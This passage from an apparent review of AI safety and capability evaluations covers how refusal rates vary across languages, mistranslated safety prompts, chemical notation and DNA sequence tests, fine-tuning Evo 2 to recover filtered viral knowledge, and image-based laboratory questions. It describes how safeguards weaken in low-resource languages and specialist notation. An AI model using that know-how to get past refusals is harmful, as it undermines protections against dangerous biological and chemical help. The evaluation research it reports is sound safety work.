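About half or more of the responses in every language were neither refusals nor harmful. For instance, a model responded to one harmful request in Kannada by writing about the Kannada language and the region's silk and sandalwood. In Shukla and colleagues' figures, the English share of such responses was in the middle of the range, although they write that these responses were much less common in English and treat them as a sign of failure outside English.

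### An item response model of safe answers

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families under up to four sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 model configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

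An LLM judge scored the responses from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as safe. They then fitted an item response model in which a safe response counts as a correct answer and a model's robustness as its ability:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%.

| Term | What it represents | What it depends on |
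|---|---|---|
| θ | Model robustness, the general tendency to respond safely | Model configuration |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English | Model configuration and language |
| β | Prompt hardness, or how difficult it is to respond safely to the prompt in English | Prompt |
| γ | Language difficulty, a shift that affects every model and prompt | Language |
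| τ | The prompt-specific gap, or extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is 0, γ is 0.5 and τ is 1.5 in another language, γ and τ cancel θ and the chance falls to 50%. Most of that fall comes from τ, so an evaluator should examine this prompt before attributing the fall to the language as a whole.

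The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ in that language by one gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed their gaps were close to zero. In simulations modelled on the real results, however, between 2.5% and 27% of the prompts chosen this way did have a gap, depending on how common gaps were overall. For prompts outside the 40, the method shrinks τ towards zero unless the data support a larger value.

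When the researchers held back all the data for one language, the fitted model still ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for predictions based only on each model's average safety rate. Results in other languages are therefore quite informative about an untested language, but they cannot show which prompts will produce unusual responses in it.

### Models that were least safe in English

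English had the highest rate of unsafe responses overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

Grok accounts for most of the effect. Its non-reasoning versions gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones, and its reasoning versions to 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its differences between languages are small in absolute terms.

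The 22 configurations also include many that are the same model with different sampling settings, so they represent fewer than 22 independent cases. If each model is counted once, six of 16 were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a second set of prompts, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations least safe in English, this time out of 53. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The pattern therefore occurs with more than one set of prompts, but a model may show it with one set and not another.

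A model that does not understand a Javanese request may give a harmless reply by accident. To see whether this explained the pattern, the team used a second language model to check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an unrelated answer. It found such signs in 2.2% of responses across the three low-resource languages combined. The table shows the results for each language, along with an unsafe rate that excludes these responses.

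| Language | Incomprehension (%) | Unsafe (%) | Unsafe, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 4.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 0.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

About 30% of the Javanese responses would have to come from misunderstood prompts to close the gap with English. The audit could have missed fluent answers to misread questions, but it is unlikely to have missed that many. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

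The researchers could not explain why some models are less safe in English. Prompts written in English may become less effective when translated, and the second set of prompts does not rule this out because it was also written in English. However, all the models received the same translations, so this effect alone would not explain why Grok and GPT showed opposite patterns.

### Mistranslation and the prompt-specific gap

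Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole set of prompts, most of which were translated well. A bad translation can still matter. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found serious faults in 40, or about 4%. The average τ was 0.58 for these 40 and 0.13 for the well-translated prompts.

The worst mistranslations produced some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car up. Only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe, and its τ of 8.2 was one of the highest in the study. An evaluator who saw only the score would think the models had weak safeguards in Bengali, even though the Bengali prompt no longer asked about theft. But the same English prompt also had unusually large gaps in six other languages, so the Bengali mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

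Models responded differently to some prompts across languages even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such prompts with very large gaps between languages and identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American social security numbers. Large gaps were also more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. This suggests that results on hate speech may be a poor guide to how refusals of weapons questions change between languages.

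Individual values of τ are less reliable than the main result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. But two reference languages agreed, on average, on only about 55 of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps. An evaluator could use τ to choose which translations to check, but not as an exact measurement.

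### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement seems to come from which models were tested. The clearest drops in refusals outside English are in small open models, while Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial services. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found a similar split on plain harmful requests. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

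Recent models often refuse harmful requests at similar rates across widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, giving 1 for a refusal and 0 for full compliance. For the 12 models that received the prompts, the four-language average was about 0.03 lower than the English score. Two DeepSeek models had a four-language average 0.03 higher than their English score, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result for that family. Grok 4.3's average matched its English score, so newer Grok models may not share the older ones' weakness in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes, also found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English.

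The remaining two models in *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language because a filter blocked all the prompts before they reached the model. Those scores therefore don't show whether the models themselves would have refused.

The type of prompt also matters. In Gaikwad's test, requests that included background text made up only a third of the prompts but produced 24 of the 35 unsafe answers. Some prompts in Zhang and colleagues' set hardly belong in a safety test. One asks how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card details. A language model rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, and a helpful answer to one of these could count as a safety failure.

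Sampling settings probably explain little of the conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' study, changing them moved each model's overall unsafe rate by at most 2.5 points, while the gap between English and Bengali was almost 17 points for Grok's non-reasoning models. The number of times each prompt is run matters more, because models switched between safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages. Shukla and colleagues set the randomness to zero and collected one answer per prompt, so they recorded a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse about half the time as a definite success or failure.

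Studies also differ in whether they count refusals or unsafe answers. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Gaikwad tested the same model in two of those languages, Swahili and Yoruba, and found that only 10% of its answers were unsafe. The prompts and graders differed, but both results can be true if many of the non-refusals were vague, wrong or off topic.

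The way results are calculated can also favour one conclusion. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) took requests that models had answered safely in English and measured how often the same requests drew unsafe answers in 78 low-resource languages. The rates were substantial for all ten models tested. But this method leaves out requests that drew unsafe answers in English and safe ones in other languages, so even a model that was less safe in English would appear to have a weakness in other languages. Migone also calculated the rate in three different ways from the same responses and found that nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the calculation.

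The evidence suggests that small open models usually refuse less often in low-resource languages than in English, often by a wide margin. Whether large commercial models refuse more or less often outside English depends on the model and the prompts, and their refusal rates mostly differ little between widely used languages.

Models can also refuse harmless questions more often outside English. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 open-ended medical questions across nine languages, and 14 of the refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer models tested almost never refused.

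### Ignorance, refusal and mistranslation in one score

An unsafe-response rate, also called a jailbreak or attack success rate, sorts every response into two groups, so several very different kinds of response are counted together.

| What happens | How a success rate usually counts it | What it shows about the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands and refuses | Safe | Nothing |
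| The model misunderstands and changes the subject | Safe | Only that this question did not reach the fact |
| The model tries to help but lacks the fact | Safe if vague, perhaps unsafe if confident | It may not hold the fact |
| A mistranslation makes the question harmless and the model answers it | Safe or unsafe, depending on the judge | Nothing |
| A filter blocks the question | Safe, or left out | Nothing |
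| The model gives a correct and harmful answer | Unsafe | It holds the fact |

Suppose two models each give unsafe responses to 10% of Swahili prompts. The first understands every prompt and refuses the other 90%, while the second never refuses but knows too little Swahili to answer the other 90% usefully. Removing the safeguards would make the first model much more dangerous but would not change the second.

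Zhang and colleagues' item response model can show whether an unsafe result is due to the tested model, the language or a particular prompt. But it has no term for knowledge, and it treats a harmless reply as a sign of robustness even when the tested model simply didn't know the answer.

Some studies now label the reasons for a safe response. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates refusals from general answers with no usable detail, misunderstandings, garbled text and replies that attribute the failure to a web page's language. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, has a category called "safe by accident", which contained 9.9% of the responses from GPT-realtime2, the safest model tested. These labels depend on the grader, and so do refusal counts. *AfriGuard* (2026) got noticeably different refusal rates in African languages from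 two automatic graders, perhaps because one of them cut off long responses.

Harmless control questions can also help show whether a vague reply is a refusal. If a model explains ordinary cell culture well in Swahili but gives only vague replies to hazardous questions of similar difficulty, those replies are probably refusals. If it does badly on both, it more likely lacks the knowledge or the language skills, or the translations are poor.

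The most direct way to measure a model's knowledge is to test a version without safeguards, as Anthropic and xAI do for many of their capability tests. Evaluators still need to count refusals in each language, because training a model to stop refusing in English may not stop it from refusing in Korean.

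## Chemical notation and biological sequences

How a molecule is written in a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question's language does. A model may correctly answer what a drug treats when given the drug's name, but fail when given its structure as a string of symbols. Chemists convert between the two forms with free software, so a test that uses only one can miss much of the information they could get from a model. Biologists have their own notation, which uses letters for the building blocks of DNA and proteins.

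### How molecules and sequences are written

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, shows how different the forms look.

| Form | Acetic acid | Where it often appears |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | acetic acid | Textbooks, labels, everyday writing |
| Systematic (IUPAC) name | ethanoic acid | Research papers, patents |
| SMILES string | CC(=O)O | Databases, chemistry software |
| InChI identifier | InChI=1S/C2H4O2/c1-2(3)4/h1H3,(H,3,4) | Database records |
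| Drawing | Lines for bonds, letters for most atoms other than carbon | Textbooks, research papers |

Systematic names follow International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) rules, so a chemist can work out the structure from the name. Common names have no standard rules, as *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, so the word "caffeine" isn't enough to work out the structure of caffeine.

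SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) lists a molecule's atoms in order along a path through the molecule. Parentheses mark a branch and an equals sign marks a double bond, so CC(=O)O describes a carbon joined to a second carbon, which holds one oxygen by a double bond and another by a single bond. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen. The path can start at any atom, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC, and software can convert both into one standard version, the canonical SMILES. InChI is designed to give each molecule a single string, with separate layers for the formula, the connections between atoms and the hydrogens.

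A plain formula contains less information than any of these. C2H6O fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether, which are different substances.

DNA sequences use four letters, A, C, G and T, and protein sequences use 20, one for each standard amino acid. Cells read the DNA of a gene three letters at a time. ATG stands for the amino acid methionine (M) and GGC for glycine (G), so the DNA sequence ATGGGC corresponds to the protein fragment MG. All four DNA letters also stand for amino acids in protein sequences, so a model has to infer which alphabet a short, unlabeled sequence uses.

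### Tokens and training documents

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. A common word such as "acid" may be a single token, while a SMILES string usually splits into several. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) attributes the poor results of early GPT models partly to this splitting, because the fragments often do not match meaningful parts of the molecule.

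The forms also appear in different documents. A leaflet that explains what a drug treats uses the drug's name, while the SMILES string is more likely to appear in a database beside the drug's molecular weight and solubility. A model's training data may contain few texts that connect the two. This is a plausible reason for the gaps researchers have measured, but the studies discussed here did not trace individual facts back to the training text.

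Two valid SMILES strings for the same molecule can produce different results. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied MolFormer, a model trained only on canonical SMILES strings. Rewriting a string in another valid way changed the model's internal activity more than introducing an error did. From this training, MolFormer may have learned the standard way to write a molecule as well as its structure.

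### How well models convert one form into another

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all previously tested models had scored near zero at writing systematic names for molecules, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini could name some molecules. On a set of simple molecules built around one ring, o3-mini named about 33% correctly at low reasoning effort and about 80% at medium or high effort.

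*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One part of the test has 50 short questions that each isolate a basic skill, and each model answered every question eight times. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for converting common names to IUPAC names, and from 29.4% to 56.6% for converting them to SMILES. On questions about the properties of compounds, reasoning models scored about 90%. Models therefore seem to know a good deal about compounds whose structures they cannot write down, although the property questions may have covered different compounds. The ranges are rough because only 30 of the 50 questions tested structures.

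The main part of *ChemInsight* has 203 harder questions, on which the best model scored 27.8% and human experts 36.3%. Differences on questions that required a SMILES answer accounted for about 82% of the variation in the models' total scores. Some of that link is automatic, since those questions count toward the total, but it still suggests that a chemistry test can largely measure skill at writing SMILES if many of its questions require it.

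Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, tested separately how well models read and write molecular notation. They generated 78,045 questions, mostly for three sizes of GPT-5, about molecules that had entered the public database PubChem after OpenAI released those models. They compared existing notations with MolJSON, their own format, which lists a molecule's atoms and bonds. In the reading test, the model had to count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms, and in the writing test it had to produce a molecule that met a set of conditions.

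| GPT-5 accuracy (%) | IUPAC name | SMILES | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: shortest path, 2,919 molecules | 82.7 | 92.2 | 98.5 |
| Writing: molecule to order, 494 sets of conditions | 76.3 | 64.0 | 95.3 |

The translation results show the same difference. GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, but SMILES to IUPAC names only 43.5%. It usually read the SMILES string correctly, so most errors in the second task must have come from writing the name. It converted 43.7% of IUPAC names correctly to SMILES and 71.0% to MolJSON. An evaluator who accepts only SMILES answers could mark a model wrong when it had worked out the right structure, much as a test that accepted only German answers missed facts in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

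Formatting also caused some of the failures. GPT-5-mini often put one line in the wrong place when it wrote an older file format for molecules. Its accuracy at converting MolJSON into that format rose from 22.1% to 41.2% under a more forgiving marking program. When asked for InChI, the same model returned an empty answer 1,369 times out of 2,100, and some of its other replies said that it could not do the conversion. Runcie and colleagues call such replies refusals, but the task was a harmless format conversion, so they probably show a lack of skill. A program that counts refusals in a hazard test could easily confuse lack of skill with refusal.

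Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025), in *ChEmREF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about notation. They tested six older models, including GPT-4o, on 100 chemicals from a guidebook for emergency crews. When the models converted between formulas, IUPAC names, SMILES and InChI, 91.7% of their answers matched exactly, compared with 60.5% for conversions that involved common names, synonyms or the four-digit UN numbers on transport labels.

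The choice of chemicals explains much of the conflict. Substances in an emergency guidebook are mostly well known, whereas Runcie and colleagues used recently registered molecules with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms. When Surana and colleagues also ran their conversion task on 100 chemicals from outside the guidebook, accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 90.9% for those in it.

Memory probably also helped the models convert between structured forms. Three of the 12 conversions start from a formula. If all 12 count equally, the 91.7% average means the models got at least two thirds of the formula questions right. A formula alone identifies some simple compounds, but for others the models presumably chose the best-known match. The prompts also differed, with a worked example and step-by-step reasoning only for the structured forms. UN numbers and common names can only be memorised, so lower scores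 on them are unsurprising.

In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out memorized answers by asking only questions that a program can answer from a molecule's structure, such as how many rings it has, which atoms belong to them, or what molecule would satisfy certain conditions. Their test has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. The best of 38 open-weight models was the larger GPT-OSS model, which scored 47.5% at high reasoning effort and 26.5% at medium effort. All ten leading models became less accurate when the researchers rewrote the SMILES strings in other valid ways.

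Reasoning effort therefore greatly affects scores on notation tests. Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low effort, so their figures probably understate what it can do. Current models are likely to do better.

Bad formatting explains only some of the wrong answers in *MolecularIQ*. The leading models typically gave answers of the right type, such as a whole number or a valid string, 80% to 90% of the time. Chemistry-specialised models averaged 18 points lower on this measure than the general models they were built from, and the best of them scored only 8.7% overall. Evaluators should not assume that extra chemistry training makes a model's knowledge easier to elicit.

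### Two opposite errors

If a test uses only notation, a model may fail because it did not connect the string with the substance, even though it knows the fact being tested. A test that uses only names can miss what the model would work out or recall from the structure. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, measured both effects by asking seven open models the same questions about 896 approved drugs, changing only how they wrote each drug. The table shows the results for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry-specialised model.

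| Question | Common name (%) | IUPAC name (%) | SMILES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 38.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 76.7 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it have? | 41.6 | 70.3 | 59.6 |

The other six models showed the same reversal. Common names were always best for medical uses, but SMILES beat them by 13 to 28 points on the benzene question.

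Saadi and Wang checked whether ChemDFM could identify the drugs from their SMILES strings, and it wrote the correct name for 62 of them. For those 62 drugs, it gave the right use 40.3% of the time (about 25 drugs) when asked by name, but 3.2% of the time (about 2 drugs) when asked by SMILES. A test that used only SMILES would therefore have missed most of the drug uses that ChemDFM could give when asked by name.

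This strict check provides little information about the general-purpose models, which could name at most seven drugs from their strings. In an easier check, the models chose between the right name and a wrong one three times, each time with a different wrong name. A model that guesses would get all three right one time in eight, or for about 112 of the 896 drugs. Qwen2.5-7B passed on 240, so perhaps 90 or more of its passes were luck.

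When Saadi and Wang gave ChemDFM a drug's common name alongside its SMILES string, its accuracy on medical uses rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, close to its score with the name alone. The models may have ignored the string when answering these questions. A further experiment, which paired one drug's string with another's name, supports this. ChemDFM usually identified the drug as the one named, and its answers about medical use largely followed the name too. But it answered the benzene question from the string, with 95.3% accuracy. It used whichever form suited the question and did not combine the two.

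The evidence that tests using names can miss a model's knowledge is weaker. A SMILES string contains the answer to the benzene question, so a correct reply shows that the model can read the string, not that it had stored the fact. An IUPAC name can also reveal the answer, as in aspirin's, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, where "benzo" indicates the ring. Saadi and Wang do not report any kind of stored fact that models recalled better from SMILES than from common names. Such facts may exist, for instance in reaction collections written only as strings, but someone would have to test for them. A capability catalogue can still count answers that a model works out as well as facts it has stored, so a test written only in names would leave gaps.

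Saadi and Wang also edited facts the models knew about particular drugs, using each drug's common name, then asked about the same facts using SMILES. In six of eight combinations of model and editing method, the edits did not reliably carry over to the SMILES questions. This resembles the uneven spread of unlearning between languages. However, the models could rarely answer from SMILES even before the edits, so there was little to change.

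These gaps may be smaller in the best current models. The largest model in the experiment has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024. A strong reasoning model might first work out the drug's name and then recall its use.

### A matched design

Evaluators can measure both errors by asking each question in every form and checking separately whether the model can read the notation. This design works best when evaluators start with harmless substances, such as caffeine, vanillin and aspirin.

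1. Choose substances that have one clear structure. Saadi and Wang started with 3,025 drugs and removed salts, mixtures, duplicates and very large or small molecules, among others.
2. Take all the forms from one database record, and use software to confirm that they describe the same molecule.
3. Write one question per fact and change only the identifier. Include facts that a model has to remember, such as a compound's use, and facts it can work out, such as the number of rings.
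4. Add a parsing check for each notation. The model could count the atoms, list the bonds or give the common name. Free-form answers are better than a choice between two, which a model can often guess.
5. Ask again with the notation and the name together. If the score rises to the level of the name alone, the model holds the fact but did not reach it from the notation.
6. Repeat some items with the same molecule written as a different valid SMILES string, to see whether the model depends on the usual spelling.
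7. Accept the answer in any form and convert structures to a standard version before marking. Count blank, invalid and wrong answers separately.

The combination of results then suggests a cause for each failure.

| Answer from the name | Answer from the notation | Parsing check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Passed | The model holds the fact but does not connect it with the notation |
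| Right | Wrong | Failed | The model cannot read this string well enough |
| Wrong | Right | Passed | The string supplies the answer, or the model learned the fact with the notation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Passed | The model may lack the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Failed | Only the name was a fair test of the fact |

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when the chemical is named and 25 when it is given as a SMILES string, with 20 correct both ways. Either test alone would undercount the 75 questions the model answered correctly in at least one form. It answered 50 only by name. If it passed the parsing check on 30 of those 50, then 20 of the failures are probably reading problems and 30 are failures to connect the string with the fact. As with languages, evaluators need repeated runs to remove lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions.

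Evaluators should run the design with and without software tools. Free chemistry programs can solve every question in *MolecularIQ*, and a database can supply a drug's name. Saadi and Wang looked up names this way for several types of fact and closed 84% to 99% of the gap between SMILES and names. A notation problem that looks serious when a model has no tools may therefore hardly matter to a user who can search a database. Specialist notation has also weakened some models' refusals, so evaluators should record refusals separately for each form.

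### A sequence as the input

Some evaluations of biological capability already give the model a sequence rather than a question about one. The Fragment Design task in the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the model a target DNA sequence, which it must divide into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and join. Biologists do this routinely, but a model that can do it could reduce the expertise someone needs to prepare dangerous genetic material. A program checks the length and number of the pieces, how they overlap and whether they rebuild the target exactly, and a design must pass every check.

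Reflection ran each of ten targets three times. Beam completed 28 of the 30 attempts and passed 23 of those, or 82.1%. Of the other five, four produced designs with faulty overlaps and one was a refusal. The two unfinished attempts ran out of time after Beam repeatedly called its tools incorrectly. Counting these two as failures would lower the score to 76.7%, while leaving out only the refusal would raise it to 85.2%.

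Beam ranked 11th of 13 models on this measure, but it solved all ten targets at least once, as did ten other models. Solving each target at least once would matter more to someone who can try again and check the result. The 82.1% figure comes from only 28 attempts, so it is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. The checks are all done by computer, so passing them does not show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a laboratory.

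Fragment Design does not show that Beam can read DNA the way it reads English. The model had Python and a standard biology package, so it could write a program that handled the sequence as a string of letters. The text knowledge tests cannot show this ability because they do not require a model to produce a working design. An evaluator could test how much the model understands without software by giving it simpler, harmless tasks, such as translating a short stretch of DNA into amino acids.

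Sequence labels need the same care as chemical names. Sequence files often begin with a line that names the gene or organism, and a model could answer from that line without using the sequence. Evaluators can test for this by running each item with both the label and the sequence, with only the sequence, and with only the label. When Saadi and Wang extended their work to proteins, using database codes that carry no meaning, they found that access to knowledge also depended on the identifier.

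### Models trained only on sequences

Developers also train models only on DNA or protein sequences. These models continue a sequence or estimate how likely it is, but they cannot read or answer text questions such as those in WMDP. A catalogue built from text questions would contain no results for them, however much they had learned about biology.

Evo 2 is a family of DNA models trained on 8.8 trillion tokens from all domains of life. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists it among models that treat each DNA letter as one token, while another family, GENERator, uses six-letter tokens. This difference affects comparisons based on perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better. A model that assigns equal probability to all four letters has a perplexity of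 4, but one that assigns equal probability to all six-letter chunks has a perplexity of 4,096. Neither model has learned anything, so the gap comes only from token size, and the raw figures are not comparable.

Wei, Che and colleagues found no framework for testing biological foundation models that was comparable to those for language models, and built one called BioRiskEval (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025). It measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, how well its scores rank mutations by their laboratory-measured effects, and whether its internal activity contains information about virulence. The team applied it to Evo 2, whose developers had excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

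Evo 2's ranking of mutations initially had an average correlation of 0.034 with the laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. This suggested that the filter had worked. After Wei and colleagues trained the model further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, the correlation rose to 0.164, which is still weak but approached the result for a protein model trained without such a filter.

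They also trained a probe, a simple program that makes predictions from a model's internal activity. Without further training of Evo 2, the probe predicted mutation effects and virulence about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The first score had therefore understated the information in the model.

Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used the same approach for a protective purpose, to detect antibiotic resistance and similar traits in DNA from mixed samples of microbes. They measured how often a probe scores a region with resistance higher than a region without it; guessing would give 0.5. A very simple probe achieved 0.888, and a somewhat more flexible one achieved 0.977. The flexible probe may do better because it extracts more of what Evo 2 learned or because it learns more from its own training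 examples. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

Other evaluations score the sequences a model generates. *ViroBench* (2026) tests DNA models by having them generate viral genes and comparing the results with real ones. Eight versions of Evo had match scores of about 25% to 27%. If the score counts matching positions, random letters would get about 25%, so these models showed little ability to reproduce particular viral genes. That is reassuring about the models as released but, given Wei and colleagues' results, not about what further training could add.

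A language model can also use a sequence model as a tool, so a person could ask a question in English and receive an answer based on knowledge the language model lacks. Testing the two models separately would not measure what they can do together.

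## Questions that depend on images

Suppose a student grows baker's yeast on a plate of nutrient jelly and asks a model whether to throw the plate away. A photograph shows smooth, cream-coloured colonies and one grey, fuzzy patch near the edge, which is mould, so the student should start again. A model that can explain how to tell mould from yeast still can't answer without the photograph, and it may overlook the patch even when it has the photograph.

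Laboratory work produces many images like this. In a gel, an electric current pulls molecules through a slab of jelly, and where they stop indicates their size. Biologists also count cells under a microscope, read plots from instruments and check maps of plasmids, which are small loops of DNA. These images follow conventions that a reader has to learn, as do chemists' drawings of molecules.

### Why practical knowledge is partly visual

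Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words. An experienced biologist sees at a glance that a culture looks unhealthy, but may struggle to list the signs. A question writer who replaces a photograph of the culture with the words "a grey, fuzzy patch" has already done the part that takes practice, which is noticing the patch and ignoring the scratches and condensation around it.

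Leaving out image questions removes a kind of knowledge from a test. Without its 172 image questions, the Virology Capabilities Test could still cover methods and troubleshooting, but it could not measure whether Beam can recognise a problem by sight. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a version of this test with 322 questions that include original photographs, some taken through a microscope. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP, partly because it targets tacit knowledge.

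Image questions still can't measure manual skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. To study manual skill, the forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio funded an experiment in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure. One group can use a leading model that accepts images, and the other can use only the internet.

### Four versions of the same item

A wrong answer to an image question does not show whether the model misread the image or didn't know what it meant. *Do You See Me* (2025) recommends reading the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. This helps, but one misreading can affect every later step and make the reasoning look like that of a model that doesn't know the subject. In examples from *Lost in Perception* (2026), a model misidentifies part of a physics or geometry diagram, so it applies the wrong principle and calculates the wrong number.

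Evaluators can separate the two causes more directly by running each item in four versions:

1. **Full item:** the photograph and the question "Should I keep this plate?"
2. **Description:** the same question with an expert's written description in place of the photograph.
3. **Text alone:** the question with neither the photograph nor the description.
4. **Recognition:** the photograph with a plain question, such as "What colour and texture is the growth near the edge?"

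The combination of results suggests what went wrong.

| Full item | Description | Text alone | Recognition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right | The model sees the feature and knows what it means |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model knows the fact but cannot see the feature |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | The model can see the feature but does not notice that it matters |
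| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model probably lacks the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot see the feature and probably lacks the fact |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The description leaves out something important |
| Right | Right | Right | Either | The wording gives away the answer, or the model guessed it |

The description needs the most care. It should say "a grey, fuzzy patch" and not "mould", because naming the mould gives away part of the answer. An expert who knows the question will also tend to mention only the relevant features. Testing the model on a second description, written by someone who has seen only the photograph, would show how much this selection helps it. Another expert should then try to answer from each description, to check that it contains enough information.

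Here are invented results for two models on 100 items.

| Version | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full item | 40 | 40 |
| Description | 75 | 45 |
| Text alone | 15 | 15 |
| Recognition | 45 | 90 |

The two models score about equally on the full items, but for different reasons. Model A has much more of the relevant knowledge but often cannot make out the details it needs in the image. Model B reads images well and gets items wrong because it lacks the knowledge. A capability catalogue should credit Model A with the 75 items it can answer from a description. This ability is more useful to a trained biologist, who could describe the plate to Model A, than to a novice, who might not know what to mention.

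### How well models read images

Models have improved greatly at simple visual questions. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. *HumanSightBench* (2026) still reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions that people find easy.

The best models now get most easy questions right, though not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, some with images. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

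Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test contains little of what those models could already do well.

Perception accounts for a smaller share of errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, 53% came from misperceiving something visible, 41% from failing to infer something the picture only implied, and 5% from faulty logic. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This agreement may mean that the models share a weakness, whereas in a translated test it would suggest a bad translation.

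Laboratory images are harder for models. For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) collected 161 tasks based on gels, cell counts, plasmid maps and similar images. They wanted the messy results of everyday work and kept a task only if independent experts agreed on the answer. When models had to answer after a single look, the best two averaged 26.5%. The highest score in any of the main subject areas was 43.5%, on evolutionary trees, while no model scored above 21.7% on counting cells and similar tasks.

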